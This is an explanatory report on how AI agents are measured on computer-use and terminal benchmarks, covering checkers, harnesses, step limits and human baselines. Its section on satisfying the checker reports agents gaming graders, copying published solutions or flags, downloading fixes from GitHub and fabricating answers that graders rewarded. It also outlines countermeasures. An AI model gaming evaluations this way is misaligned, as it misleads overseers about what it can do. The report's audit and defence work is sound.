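# Measured progress of AI agents on computer-use and terminal benchmarks against human baselines

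## What agent benchmarks test and the progress figures most often quoted

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a computer by taking an action, observing the result, and then choosing the next action. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on a real or simulated computer. After each attempt, a program called the checker inspects the outcome and checks whether the agent completed the task. The success rate is the share of tasks that the checker accepts. For instance, *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that an agent running on OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 tasks, a success rate of 58.3%.

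The most often quoted figures come from three benchmarks. OSWorld covers ordinary desktop work, mostly through a graphical interface, with windows, menus and buttons operated by mouse and keyboard. Terminal-Bench covers work in a terminal, a text window where the user types commands. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which solving the problem reveals a secret string (the flag) that proves success.

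### The loop, the harness and the machine

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a written instruction and a view of the desktop as a screenshot, a text list of the elements on the screen, or both. The agent responds with a short piece of code that performs an action, such as clicking a particular point or pressing a key combination. Software runs the code and returns an updated view of the screen. This repeats until the agent declares the task done or impossible, or reaches the step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15 actions per task.

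Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, wrote the same cycle down as three operations at each step *t*:

$$r_t, a_t = \text{Act}(m_t)$$

$$s_t, o_t = \text{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

$$m_{t+1} = \text{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

Here *m* is the agent's memory, *r* is its written response, *a* is the action inside that response (a typed command), *s* is the state of the computer and *o* is the resulting output. The AI model performs only the first line. The harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, passes it observations and carries out its actions, performs the other two. Small decisions in the harness can matter a good deal. Zhang and colleagues limited the memory to the original prompt and the last three exchanges, so a password that the agent read at step 2 was no longer in memory by step 6 unless the agent had copied it into its running notes.

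The Terminal-Bench developers wrote a very plain harness, Terminus, as a neutral test-bed. It gives the model a terminal window to send keystrokes to, and no other tools. Codex and Claude Code are also harnesses, which OpenAI and Anthropic offer as products for programmers.

Some of an agent's mistakes could damage a real machine, so benchmark developers run it in a disposable environment. OSWorld uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs as a program on a real computer. The developers can save the virtual machine's state as a snapshot and restore it before every attempt. Terminal-Bench and Cybench use containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and programs. Containers are lighter than virtual machines because they share the core of the host computer's operating system.

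### One task of each kind

In one desktop task from OSWorld, the agent has to find the right setting in Chrome's menus and delete the cookies that Amazon has stored. A checker then reads the cookie data from the virtual machine and looks for anything from Amazon. The benchmark contains 369 tasks, of which 101 involve more than one application. Thirty are impossible because they require features that the software has dropped or never had, and the agent passes these by reporting that they cannot be done.

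According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), a Terminal-Bench task consists of a written instruction, a container, a set of automatic tests and a reference solution that proves the task can be solved. In one early task, the agent had to fit two known peaks in a Raman spectrum, a record of how light scatters from a material. The data file gave wavelengths in nanometres, but the positions of such peaks are usually given in wavenumbers. An agent using Terminus missed the difference and looked for the peaks in the wrong place. Its fit returned negative amplitudes and absurdly wide peaks, which the agent accepted after announcing a sanity check. Nothing crashed, so knowing the right commands was not enough; the agent also had to notice that the numbers made no physical sense.

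Zhang and colleagues use MOTP, a capture-the-flag challenge from a Hong Kong competition. The target is a website that asks for a username, a password and one-time codes. The agent receives a copy of the site's source code with a dummy flag in it, while the live server holds the real one. One file shows that the username and password are both "admin". Another checks the one-time codes with a loose equality test, which in the programming language PHP treats the value "true" as equal to almost any text. An agent that notices both faults can send "true" in place of the codes, log in and collect the flag. The checker then only has to compare the agent's flag with the real one.

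### The figures from the AI Index

The most widely quoted progress figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It reports that the best success rate on OSWorld rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, the latter with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Scores rose from 20% in February 2025 to 77.3% in early 2026 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and from 15% in 2024 to 93% on Cybench, the steepest rise among the agent benchmarks in the survey. The starting figures are harder to trace than the final ones. The 20% score is dated nine months before Terminal-Bench 2.0 was released in November 2025 (Merrill and Shaw, 2025, *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*), and the original Cybench paper reports a best unaided single-attempt score of 17.5%, not 15%.

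The figures lost some of their context as they spread. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford's own summary, presented the Terminal-Bench score as agents' success rate on "real-world tasks", although the benchmark consists of 89 hand-written exercises in containers. Stanford HAI had also written that agents still fail roughly one in three attempts on "structured benchmarks". VentureBeat's headline changed these to "production attempts", which would mean attempts in live business use, where nobody had measured the failure rate.

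Newer results have overtaken all three figures. Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of OSWorld, according to an Anthropic table that CodingFleet reproduced in June 2026. GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness had reached 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by April, according to Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* (2026), a copy of the official leaderboard. *Cybench*, a digest of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both scored 100% on the 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges that the company runs.

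Developers have moved on to harder successor benchmarks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* already reports results on OSWorld 2.0, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% on it for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task. That score is almost identical to the human baseline on the original OSWorld, but this is a coincidence because the tasks are different.

### What the figures compare agents with

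A human baseline is the result recorded for people on the same benchmark. Of the three headline figures, only the OSWorld figure comes with a human percentage for comparison.

| Benchmark | AI Index 2026 | Newer result | Human comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | about 12% to 66.3% | 85.0% (OSWorld-Verified) | Success rate: people completed about 72% of the tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 20% to 77.3% | 82.0% | None in the AI Index |
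| Cybench | 15% to 93% | 100% (35 of 40 challenges) | Time: the fastest human team needed from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes, depending on the challenge |

On OSWorld, computer science students who had not seen the tasks before completed about 72% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.3%, about 6 percentage points lower. Stanford HAI also plots benchmark results on a common scale where the human baseline equals 100%, which puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 92%. Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0%, above the human baseline, but it worked on corrected versions of the tasks, while the students worked on the originals.

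Cybench has no human success rate to compare with the 93% score. It records a first solve time for each challenge, which is the time the fastest team needed in the original competition. This measured difficulty well in 2024, when no agent working without hints solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. But a first solve time exists only for a challenge that somebody solved, so in that sense people have solved 100% of Cybench. The fastest team may differ from one challenge to the next, and the teams that failed are not recorded. First solve times therefore cannot show how many challenges a typical professional would solve.

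For Terminal-Bench, Stanford HAI gives no human figure of either sort. The reference solutions show that each task can be solved, but not what share of them an experienced engineer would finish in the time allowed, so 77.3% could be above or below human performance.

### What to ask of such a figure

To interpret an agent's benchmark score against a human baseline, readers need to know which people set the baseline, what counted as success, which system was run, and whether the tasks stayed the same. Differences in these factors can change a result more than a year of progress does.

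WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on imitation websites. Stanford HAI compares the best agent's score of 74.3% with a human baseline of 78.2%. Xie and colleagues had their own students try 100 of the tasks, and those students completed 88%. The agent is therefore about 4 or 14 points behind people, depending on which group of students is the baseline. The agent's score is the same in both comparisons, though the 100 tasks may have been a little easier than the full set.

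An agent's score depends on whether a benchmark counts only completed tasks or also gives credit for partial progress. Zhang and colleagues measured both in Cybench by splitting each challenge into smaller questions, such as which file contains the faulty code. OpenAI's o1-preview captured the flag in 10.0% of the challenges when it worked without these questions. When given them, it answered an average of 46.8% per challenge, the highest share among the eight models in the study.

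A benchmark score measures a model and its harness together, but headlines usually name only the model. Anthropic reports a score of 88.0% for Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the Terminal-Bench team, which ran the model in Claude Code, reports 83.8%. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, lists only the result from the best-scoring agent for each model version. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a model can do, but it favors models that many teams have tried in many harnesses.

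Terminal-Bench is also the clearest case of a benchmark whose tasks changed while its name stayed the same. In May 2026 the developers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, according to Terminal-Bench (2026). One task had asked for a PostgreSQL query while its tests expected output from a different system, Spark SQL. After the repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code improved by 12.1%, although the model had not changed. Version 3.0 introduced harder tasks, and Claude Fable 5, which had scored 83.8% on version 2.1, scored 33.8%. For version 4.0 the developers removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave agents a flat limit of eight hours per task. They state that earlier attempts must be rerun before anyone compares them. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7% on that version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. A chart that joined 77.3%, 33.8%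 and 57.7% under the single label "Terminal-Bench" would show scores falling sharply in 2026 and then recovering about half the loss, even though the models improved throughout and the tasks became harder.

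## How a benchmark decides that a task has been done

OSWorld, Terminal-Bench and Cybench all grade an attempt by inspecting the results of the agent's work, which researchers call execution-based grading. An agent that wrongly reports success gets no credit for the claim. The success rate therefore depends on the checkers as well as on the agent, and audits of OSWorld suggest that faulty checkers have shifted its scores by several percentage points.

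### One desktop task from start to verdict

Xie and colleagues give the configuration of one OSWorld task in which the agent has to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet from a folder of receipts. Before the agent starts, software restores the virtual machine from its snapshot, downloads the spreadsheet and the receipt images, and opens the spreadsheet, so the agent begins with work already in progress. For some tasks the software also runs preparatory commands, such as turning to the fifth page of a presentation.

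The agent then reads the receipts and enters the transactions by any method. When the agent stops, the software brings the spreadsheet's window to the front, then collects the agent's spreadsheet from the virtual machine and a reference spreadsheet with the correct entries from online storage. A function compares a specified range of cells in the two files and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure, although the rules allow a fraction for a partly finished task. OSWorld 2.0 also reports partial scores.

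The task of deleting Amazon's cookies needs no reference file. In the simplified checker that Xie and colleagues print, the comparison function looks only for cookies from amazon.com, so an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser would also pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that checkers also inspect whatever the agent should have left unchanged.

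The evidence is often harder to reach than a file. To check the recipients of an unsent email, the OSWorld developers read the text list of elements on the screen. For the code editor VS Code, they wrote an extension to report its internal settings. The 369 tasks use 134 different evaluation functions, and designing the evaluation took about two hours per task. For each task, two authors who had not written it then tried to complete it, partly to catch wrong verdicts.

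### Terminal tests and secret strings

Besides comparing files, the automatic tests of a terminal benchmark can run a program that the agent has written and check its output on chosen inputs. They accept any program that gives the right output, however it is written, but they can also accept one that fails on inputs they don't include. In KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for graphics processors, the tests varied the numbers in the input data but never the data's shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the benchmark therefore overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

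Cybench has the simplest checker of the three benchmarks, since it only compares the flag an agent submits with the correct one. The flag is too complex to guess, and the agent has no direct access to the container that holds it. Zhu and colleagues checked ten agent benchmarks against a list of possible faults, and Cybench passed every item that applied to its tasks and grading. But it failed an item on reporting because its developers had taken no measures against contamination, the leaking of answers into what a model has learned or can look up. An agent that submits the correct flag may have found it in a published solution.

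### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker makes a false acceptance when it passes an attempt that did not accomplish the task, and a false rejection when it fails an attempt that did. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) say in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that the checker should avoid both errors by testing exactly what the task statement declares.

When Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld, it found checkers that fail correct work and checkers that pass bad work. In one task, a user wants to see the rental cars available at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, sorted by number of seats. The checker also requires the time to be 12PM on both dates, which the instruction never mentions, so an agent that picks 10AM fails despite doing what the user asked. In another task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user asks the agent to zoom out a little.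 The checker tests only whether the zoom level has fallen, so an agent could shrink the sheet to an impractical 10% and still pass.

One task asks the agent to fill the blanks in a list of prices with the average and then find the median. The stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculates 25.27, so an agent that does the arithmetic correctly fails.

The audit was a manual one. One of its two authors inspected and classified all 361 tasks in the version that most evaluators use, which leaves out eight tasks involving Google Drive. The other author gave a second opinion on a random sample, and the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed. They estimate that:

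- about 10% of the tasks have errors serious enough to make them invalid;
- about 10% rely on live data from the internet, so they can become harder or impossible as websites change;
- about 15% require only a terminal;
- a further 30% allow the agent to replace much of the intended mouse work with terminal commands and Python scripts.

These judgements come from two people, who did not always agree. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on each of three slides, without making clear whether the text or the box should move. On two of the slides, the boxes are also grouped. One author thought this fatally ambiguous, while the other guessed, and the guess matched the stored answer. They give no number for such borderline cases, but they found many, and in some of them guessing what the user meant was by far the hardest part of the task.

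The terminal and scripting estimates do not describe errors. A short script is a good way to fill every blank cell with the value above it, and OSWorld's checkers generally do not check how a task was done. But the two shares together make up almost half the benchmark, so a model could improve its OSWorld score a good deal by getting better at writing scripts, without getting any better at operating menus and buttons.

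Many checkers for OSWorld's Chrome tasks look for elements at particular places in a live web page's code, so they break when the page is redesigned. Zhu and colleagues found that such changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks by mid-2025. This lowered the measured success rate of UI-TARS, then the leading openly available agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points on the Chrome section. Thirteen tasks are about 3.5% of the whole benchmark, which is enough to change the order of closely ranked agents.

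### Impossible tasks

OSWorld sensibly includes some impossible tasks, because real users do ask for features that do not exist. But an agent that answered "cannot be done" every time, without looking at anything, would pass 30 of the 369 tasks, or 8.1%.

An agent that always declared the task impossible would have scored 8.1%. In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested 12 models in 26 combinations of model and screen input, and only five combinations scored higher. All five used GPT-4 or its variants GPT-4V and GPT-4o. The impossible tasks are unevenly spread, with 15 among the 49 tasks in the category for VS Code and the image editor GIMP. The agent that always refuses would have scored 30.6% in that category, where the best score among the tested combinations was 26.5%.

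A score of 5% or 8% was therefore very weak evidence of any ability to use a computer, and a different sentence in the prompt could have changed it. The models did not necessarily earn their points by refusing, since Xie and colleagues' prompt told them not to give up easily and to try their best.

This problem has been worse in other benchmarks. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, 38% of the airline tasks are impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The checker counts such a task as a success if the database is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns empty responses therefore scores 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. OSWorld requires the agent to state that the task is infeasible, so a crash or an empty reply receives no credit.

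Developers also struggle to be sure that a task is impossible, because they have to rule out every possible method. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), in which OSWorld's maintainers describe a large repair of the benchmark, gives examples of tasks they had wrongly labelled infeasible. One was changing VS Code's background, which they listed because the editor has no built-in option for it, but an agent can do it by installing an extension. An agent that found this method was marked wrong, while one that refused every task got the point.

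The 8% floor no longer matters much for ranking the best agents, which score ten times as much. But an agent that never refused a task could not score above about 92%.

### The repair of July 2025

The OSWorld developers spent more than 400 hours checking their tasks before the first release, but over the next 15 months users including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI reported about 300 problems. A team of roughly ten people spent about two months on repairs, and XLANG Lab released the repaired benchmark as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. The team concluded that reliable grading "consumes more human resources than we imagined".

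Many of the faults were false rejections. One task asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. The instruction did not cover the empty line between them, but the checker accepted only one treatment of it. Other checkers rejected spreadsheet formulas equivalent to the expected one, or failed a file over formatting that did not affect its content. In a task that joined two data files, nobody had specified what to do with the header rows, so the team decided to accept every reasonable way of joining the files.

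Other faults were in the starting state. To place the cursor on the ninth line of a document, the software pressed the "down" key eight times in quick succession. If a slow computer had not finished loading the word processor, the cursor ended up in the wrong place before the agent had done anything, and the agent could lose points as a result.

XLANG Lab's team mostly repaired the checkers and reworded an instruction only when they saw no alternative, to keep new scores as close as possible to old ones. Epoch AI, however, reports that the July update changed most of the instructions as well as the checkers. By the time of Epoch AI's review, the maintainers had changed about another 10% of the instructions. Two scores labelled "OSWorld-Verified" may therefore come from slightly different tests if they were recorded several months apart.

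A little algebra shows why repairs can raise a score when the agent has not improved. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent really accomplishes, *a* the share of its correct results that the checkers falsely reject, and *b* the share of its incorrect results that they falsely accept. The reported success rate *s* is then

$$s = p(1-a) + (1-p)b$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent accomplishes 70% of the tasks, and that the checkers reject 15% of its correct work and accept 2% of its incorrect work. Its reported score is 60.1%. If a repair cuts false rejections from 15% to 5%, the score rises to 67.1%, although the agent's work is the same. Repairing an overly lax checker lowers the score, because the checker then accepts less incorrect work. Fixing a broken website task, or giving partial credit where a checker returned only 0 or 1, can also raise the score. The repair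 of Terminal-Bench in May 2026 had the same kind of effect on the score of an unchanged Claude Opus 4.6.

Scores from old and new agents can be compared if the agents are run on the same version of the benchmark, as XLANG Lab did with several leading agents after the repair. The difference between a 2024 score on the original OSWorld and a 2026 score on OSWorld-Verified reflects both better agents and repairs to the benchmark. The best score rose from about 12% to more than 80%, so repairs cannot account for most of the rise, but they could easily account for a five-point gap between two agents tested a year apart.

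### How often the repaired checkers are wrong

Two audits in 2026 found that OSWorld-Verified still rejects a fair amount of correct work. Dong and colleagues examined 150 attempts that checkers on five benchmarks had marked as failures, and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. Of the 57 attempts from OSWorld-Verified, eight had completed the task in a way the checker did not recognise. Two more had failed because the task was broken, including one that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery information. These ten make up 17.5% of the OSWorld-Verified failures, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 29%.

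If 14% of the attempts that checkers marked as failures had actually succeeded, an agent that scored 60% should have scored between five and six points higher, and an agent that scored 85% about two points higher. But the rate may not stay the same as agents improve. Better agents stop failing the easier tasks, while a task with an unsatisfiable checker fails every agent, so faulty tasks may account for a growing share of the remaining failures. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of tasks have serious errors, which is close to the 15% that Claude Fable 5 fails.

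False acceptances appear to be rarer. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a manual review of every attempt by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that OSWorld-Verified's checkers had accepted, which found no false acceptances. Two annotators agreed that 34 of the rejected attempts had succeeded. In at least one of these, the agent had used typed commands where the checker expected evidence of work in the graphical interface. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they cannot confirm the finding about acceptances, and Epoch AI's zoom example shows that some checkers are lax. On balance, the evidence suggests that OSWorld's checkers understate what an honest agent can do more often than they overstate it.

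Builders would like to hand this laborious work to AI, but the results on desktop tasks are poor so far. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports that automatically generated checkers wrongly accepted 25.9% of failed attempts on OSWorld. *OSReward* (2026) reports that AI judges, which examine the record of an attempt, also tend to accept failed attempts on desktop tasks. The best judges agree with human-written checkers nearly 90% of the time on mobile tasks, but well below that on desktop tasks. *VeriCUA* also describes a system that inspects the application before writing its checks and abstains when the evidence is inconclusive. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, this cut false acceptances from 16.9% to 7.7% but left 18% of attempts undecided.

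### Satisfying the checker without doing the task

The errors described so far arise when an agent tries to do what the user asked. An agent can also pass in a way the benchmark's developers did not intend. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes two forms of this. Solution contamination occurs when the model obtains information that reveals the answer. Grader gaming occurs when the model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to score well without fulfilling the purpose of the task.

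Both forms occur, but how often depends heavily on the benchmark and on what an auditor counts. CAISI found successes that came from cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs. It identified three such cases with GPT-5 and one with o3, all involving solutions found online, and none with the other models it examined. These cases are far too few to explain the rise in Cybench scores.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported a higher figure on its own capture-the-flag challenges. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The two figures measure different things. CAISI's is a minimum for successes obtained by cheating. The British definition, as quoted by CyberScoop, covers any forbidden or out-of-scope action aimed at a shortcut, so an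 attempt can count as cheating and still earn no points.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether a benchmark's score overstates the ability it is supposed to measure. By this standard, an agent can make the score misleading without breaking any rule. They audited 2,385 attempts from 15 agent benchmarks. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, 67% of passing attempts relied on a shortcut, usually finding the source paper and copying its solution. When agents worked without access to the source, their average score fell by 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the other sets of attempts showed no shortcuts.

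These rates cannot be applied to the benchmarks behind the headline figures. Shao and colleagues examined only 52 Terminal-Bench attempts that were already under suspicion and confirmed a misleading score in four, which shows that the problem exists there but not how common it is across the benchmark. Their audit did not include OSWorld. OSWorld's reference files are public and its virtual machines are online, so an agent could in principle download the expected result, but Epoch AI knew of no case in which one had.

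An agent can get a misleading score without trying to cheat. In one benchmark that Shao and colleagues examined, an empty submission received full marks. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open model for office work, describes training tasks that required the model to interpret images without a working tool for doing so. The model made up plausible answers, and the grader rewarded them. In the latest audit of 4,352 attempts, the developers confirmed four cases of deliberate gaming, all on the same task. They blame faulty tasks and grading software more than any strategy by the model.

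### Countermeasures

The most direct protection is to keep grading materials out of the agent's reach. Occamy's developers add the grading files only after they have sealed off the agent's process. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve scientific machine-learning models. They cannot access the final test data, and a separate agent computes the score with standard evaluation code. Terminal-Bench 3.0 also uses a separate verifier.

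Internet access is harder to settle, because cutting the connection would prevent an agent from looking up a published flag but would also make many ordinary web tasks impossible. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend that a benchmark with its own imitation websites allow only approved addresses, and that one using the live web log what the agent retrieves. Copies of websites also solve the problem of redesigns, because the benchmark's developers control them. XLANG Lab had begun to build such copies at the time of its repair.

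Benchmark builders increasingly check the record of each attempt as well as its result. Human reviewers cannot read thousands of long records, and spot checks easily miss behaviour as rare as the cheating on Cybench, so CAISI uses AI tools to help search them. These tools also miss cases, so an audit that finds no cheating is evidence, but not proof, that every success was genuine. On a hand-labelled sample, Shao and colleagues' detector found 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones.

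Checkers need testing before release. A reference solution and valid alternatives to it should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. Zhu and colleagues applied such checks to CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites with known security flaws. One of its checkers had counted an attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the command had not run. Fixing such faults removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues also ask developers to publish a trivial agent's score next to the real results, which for OSWorld would have shown the 8.1% floor from the start.

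Shao and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the audit after every change to the tasks, harness, scoring or agents, because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that all earlier agents missed.

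## How tools, step limits and repeated attempts change a score

Even with a perfect checker, an agent's success rate depends on the test conditions. The same model can solve more tasks if it is allowed to take more actions, type commands as well as click, follow prewritten instructions, or try several times. A score therefore applies to a model with a particular harness, set of permitted actions, step limit, level of spending and number of attempts.

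### The step limit

OSWorld's evaluators usually set the step limit at 15, 50 or 100, according to *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists several systems at all three limits.

| System | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
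| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |

Raising the limit from 15 to 50 steps added 15.2 percentage points to Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, and raising it from 50 to 100 added only 4.8. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.5 points lower with 100 steps than with 50, but that drop could easily be chance. Both of its results come from single runs, and Agent S3 with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across its ten recorded runs.

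The step limit also affects comparisons over time. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps in 2024, while the leading systems of 2026 had 100, so part of the rise in OSWorld scores, though probably the smaller part, comes from the higher limit. With only 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored more than three times as high as the best model of 2024, although it worked on the repaired tasks.

The amount of work in a step also varies. In Agent S3, a harness from the company Simular, the main agent can use one step to call a coding agent, which may write and run code up to 20 times before it reports back. An agent that can only click might need dozens of steps for the same job.

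### Tools and ready-made recipes

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's tools matter on macOS. It has 676 tasks in 25 applications and a limit of 50 steps per task. In one task, the agent has to find the macOS version in the terminal, look up its release year in Safari, and create a reminder due in that year.

Researchers ran eight models in three harnesses. The plain harness shows the model screenshots and lets it control only the mouse and keyboard. AgentS3 also lets the model run code and AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling applications. OpenClaw, which runs on the Mac itself, also adds memory, web search and 53 "skills", which are ready-made instructions for common chores. The skill for Apple's Reminders explains how to add and complete items with typed commands, so the agent doesn't have to find the right button on the screen.

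| Model and tasks | Plain harness | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, all tasks | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, tasks with a recipe | 55.9% | 84.3% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, tasks without a recipe | 16.2% | 48.8% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4, all tasks | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4, tasks with a recipe | 67.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4, tasks without a recipe | 45.6% | 41.9% | 33.8% |

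On the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.2% in the plain harness and 73.7% in OpenClaw, a gain of 34.5 points. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing, so its 19-point lead over Claude in the plain harness became a 13-point deficit in OpenClaw.

Fu and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's advantage comes mainly from its recipes, not from the design of the harness. With Claude, the recipes explain OpenClaw's lead over AgentS3, because Claude scored 5 points higher in OpenClaw on tasks with a recipe and 3 points lower on tasks without one. OpenClaw's lead over the plain harness is much larger, and most of it must come from other features, such as typed commands, because Claude still scored 29 points higher in OpenClaw on tasks without a recipe.

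The recipes made more difference for GPT-5.4, which scored 10 points higher in OpenClaw than in the plain harness on tasks with a recipe and 12 points lower on tasks without one. Five of the eight models scored lower in OpenClaw than in the plain harness without a recipe. Two of those five, both from the InternVL family, scored zero on every kind of task because they could not write tool calls in the format OpenClaw requires. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* reported that OpenClaw "lost its edge completely" on tasks without a recipe, which is wrong for Claude.

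In OpenClaw, Claude scored 89.4% on tasks with a recipe and 45.6% on tasks without one. This gap also overstates how much recipes help, because the tasks without a recipe were harder. Claude's score dropped from 55.9% to 16.2% between the same two groups in the plain harness, which has no recipes.

The plain harness may also have lowered Claude's score. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all received the same generic prompt, which asked for Python code to move the mouse. Claude sometimes clicked the same spot ten times without effect. Two months later, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 69.2% on the same benchmark for a model that used only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The model ran on physical Macs instead of virtual machines, and the official checker gave it no credit for any of the 12 clock tasks. An agent trained well for the graphical interface can therefore come close to OpenClaw's best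 score without typed tool calls or recipes.

Claude cost $1.35 per task in OpenClaw and $0.98 in the plain harness, but it solved so many more tasks in OpenClaw that its cost per solved task was lower there, at $1.83 compared with $2.50. GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw cost only $0.66 per solved task. A buyer with a fixed budget and many easy tasks might reasonably prefer GPT-5.4 despite its lower score.

### Harness effects beyond macOS

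On OSWorld, two models also scored higher in a harness than on their own. With a limit of 100 steps, o3 scored 23.0% on its own and 56.0% in the harness Agent S2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on its own and 81.5% in the harness Pointer. Pointer let the model run code, which helps on OSWorld. Epoch AI estimates that scripts or terminal commands can do much of the work in nearly half of the benchmark's tasks.

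Harnesses for terminal work all offer typed commands, but the choice of harness can still change a model's score. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports tests of four models in four harnesses on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. One model, from MiniMax, scored 18.0 points higher in the harness OpenCode than in DeepAgents, averaged over four runs. But no harness was best for every model, and the harness with the highest average score across models led the runner-up by only 1.3 points.

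*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested whether changing the harness alters results any more than running the same harness again. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same one. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points.

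OpenCode was an exception with two models. With Qwen3.8-27B, it trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it does not continue a response cut off at the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Costs varied more than scores. For one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

Internet access mattered far more than the choice of harness. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed web access.

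The macOS and software repair results are compatible. A harness can raise a score substantially when it gives the model an ability it lacked, such as running commands, and can lower it sharply when the model cannot handle the harness's format. Differences between well-developed coding harnesses are usually small, and a gap of a few points between single runs is weak evidence that one is better. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

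### Success once and success every time

Pass@1, the ordinary success rate, is the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all *k*. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to be right every time.

Researchers can estimate both from *n* attempts at each task, of which *c* succeed:

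$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all tasks, and each bracketed pair gives the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from a group. Suppose an agent solves one task in 7 of 10 attempts. The ten attempts form 45 possible pairs, of which 21 contain two successes and 3 contain two failures. For this task, pass^2 is therefore 21/45, or 47%, and pass@2 is 42/45, or 93%.

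On MacAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw solved 73.7% of tasks in a single attempt (pass@1), 85.2% at least once in four attempts (pass@4) and 58.6% in all four (pass^4). The harness and step limit were the same for all three figures. If every task had a 73.7% chance of success on each independent attempt, the agent would solve more than 99% of tasks at least once (1 − 0.263⁴) and about 30% all four times (0.737⁴). The real figures are much closer together because Claude solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

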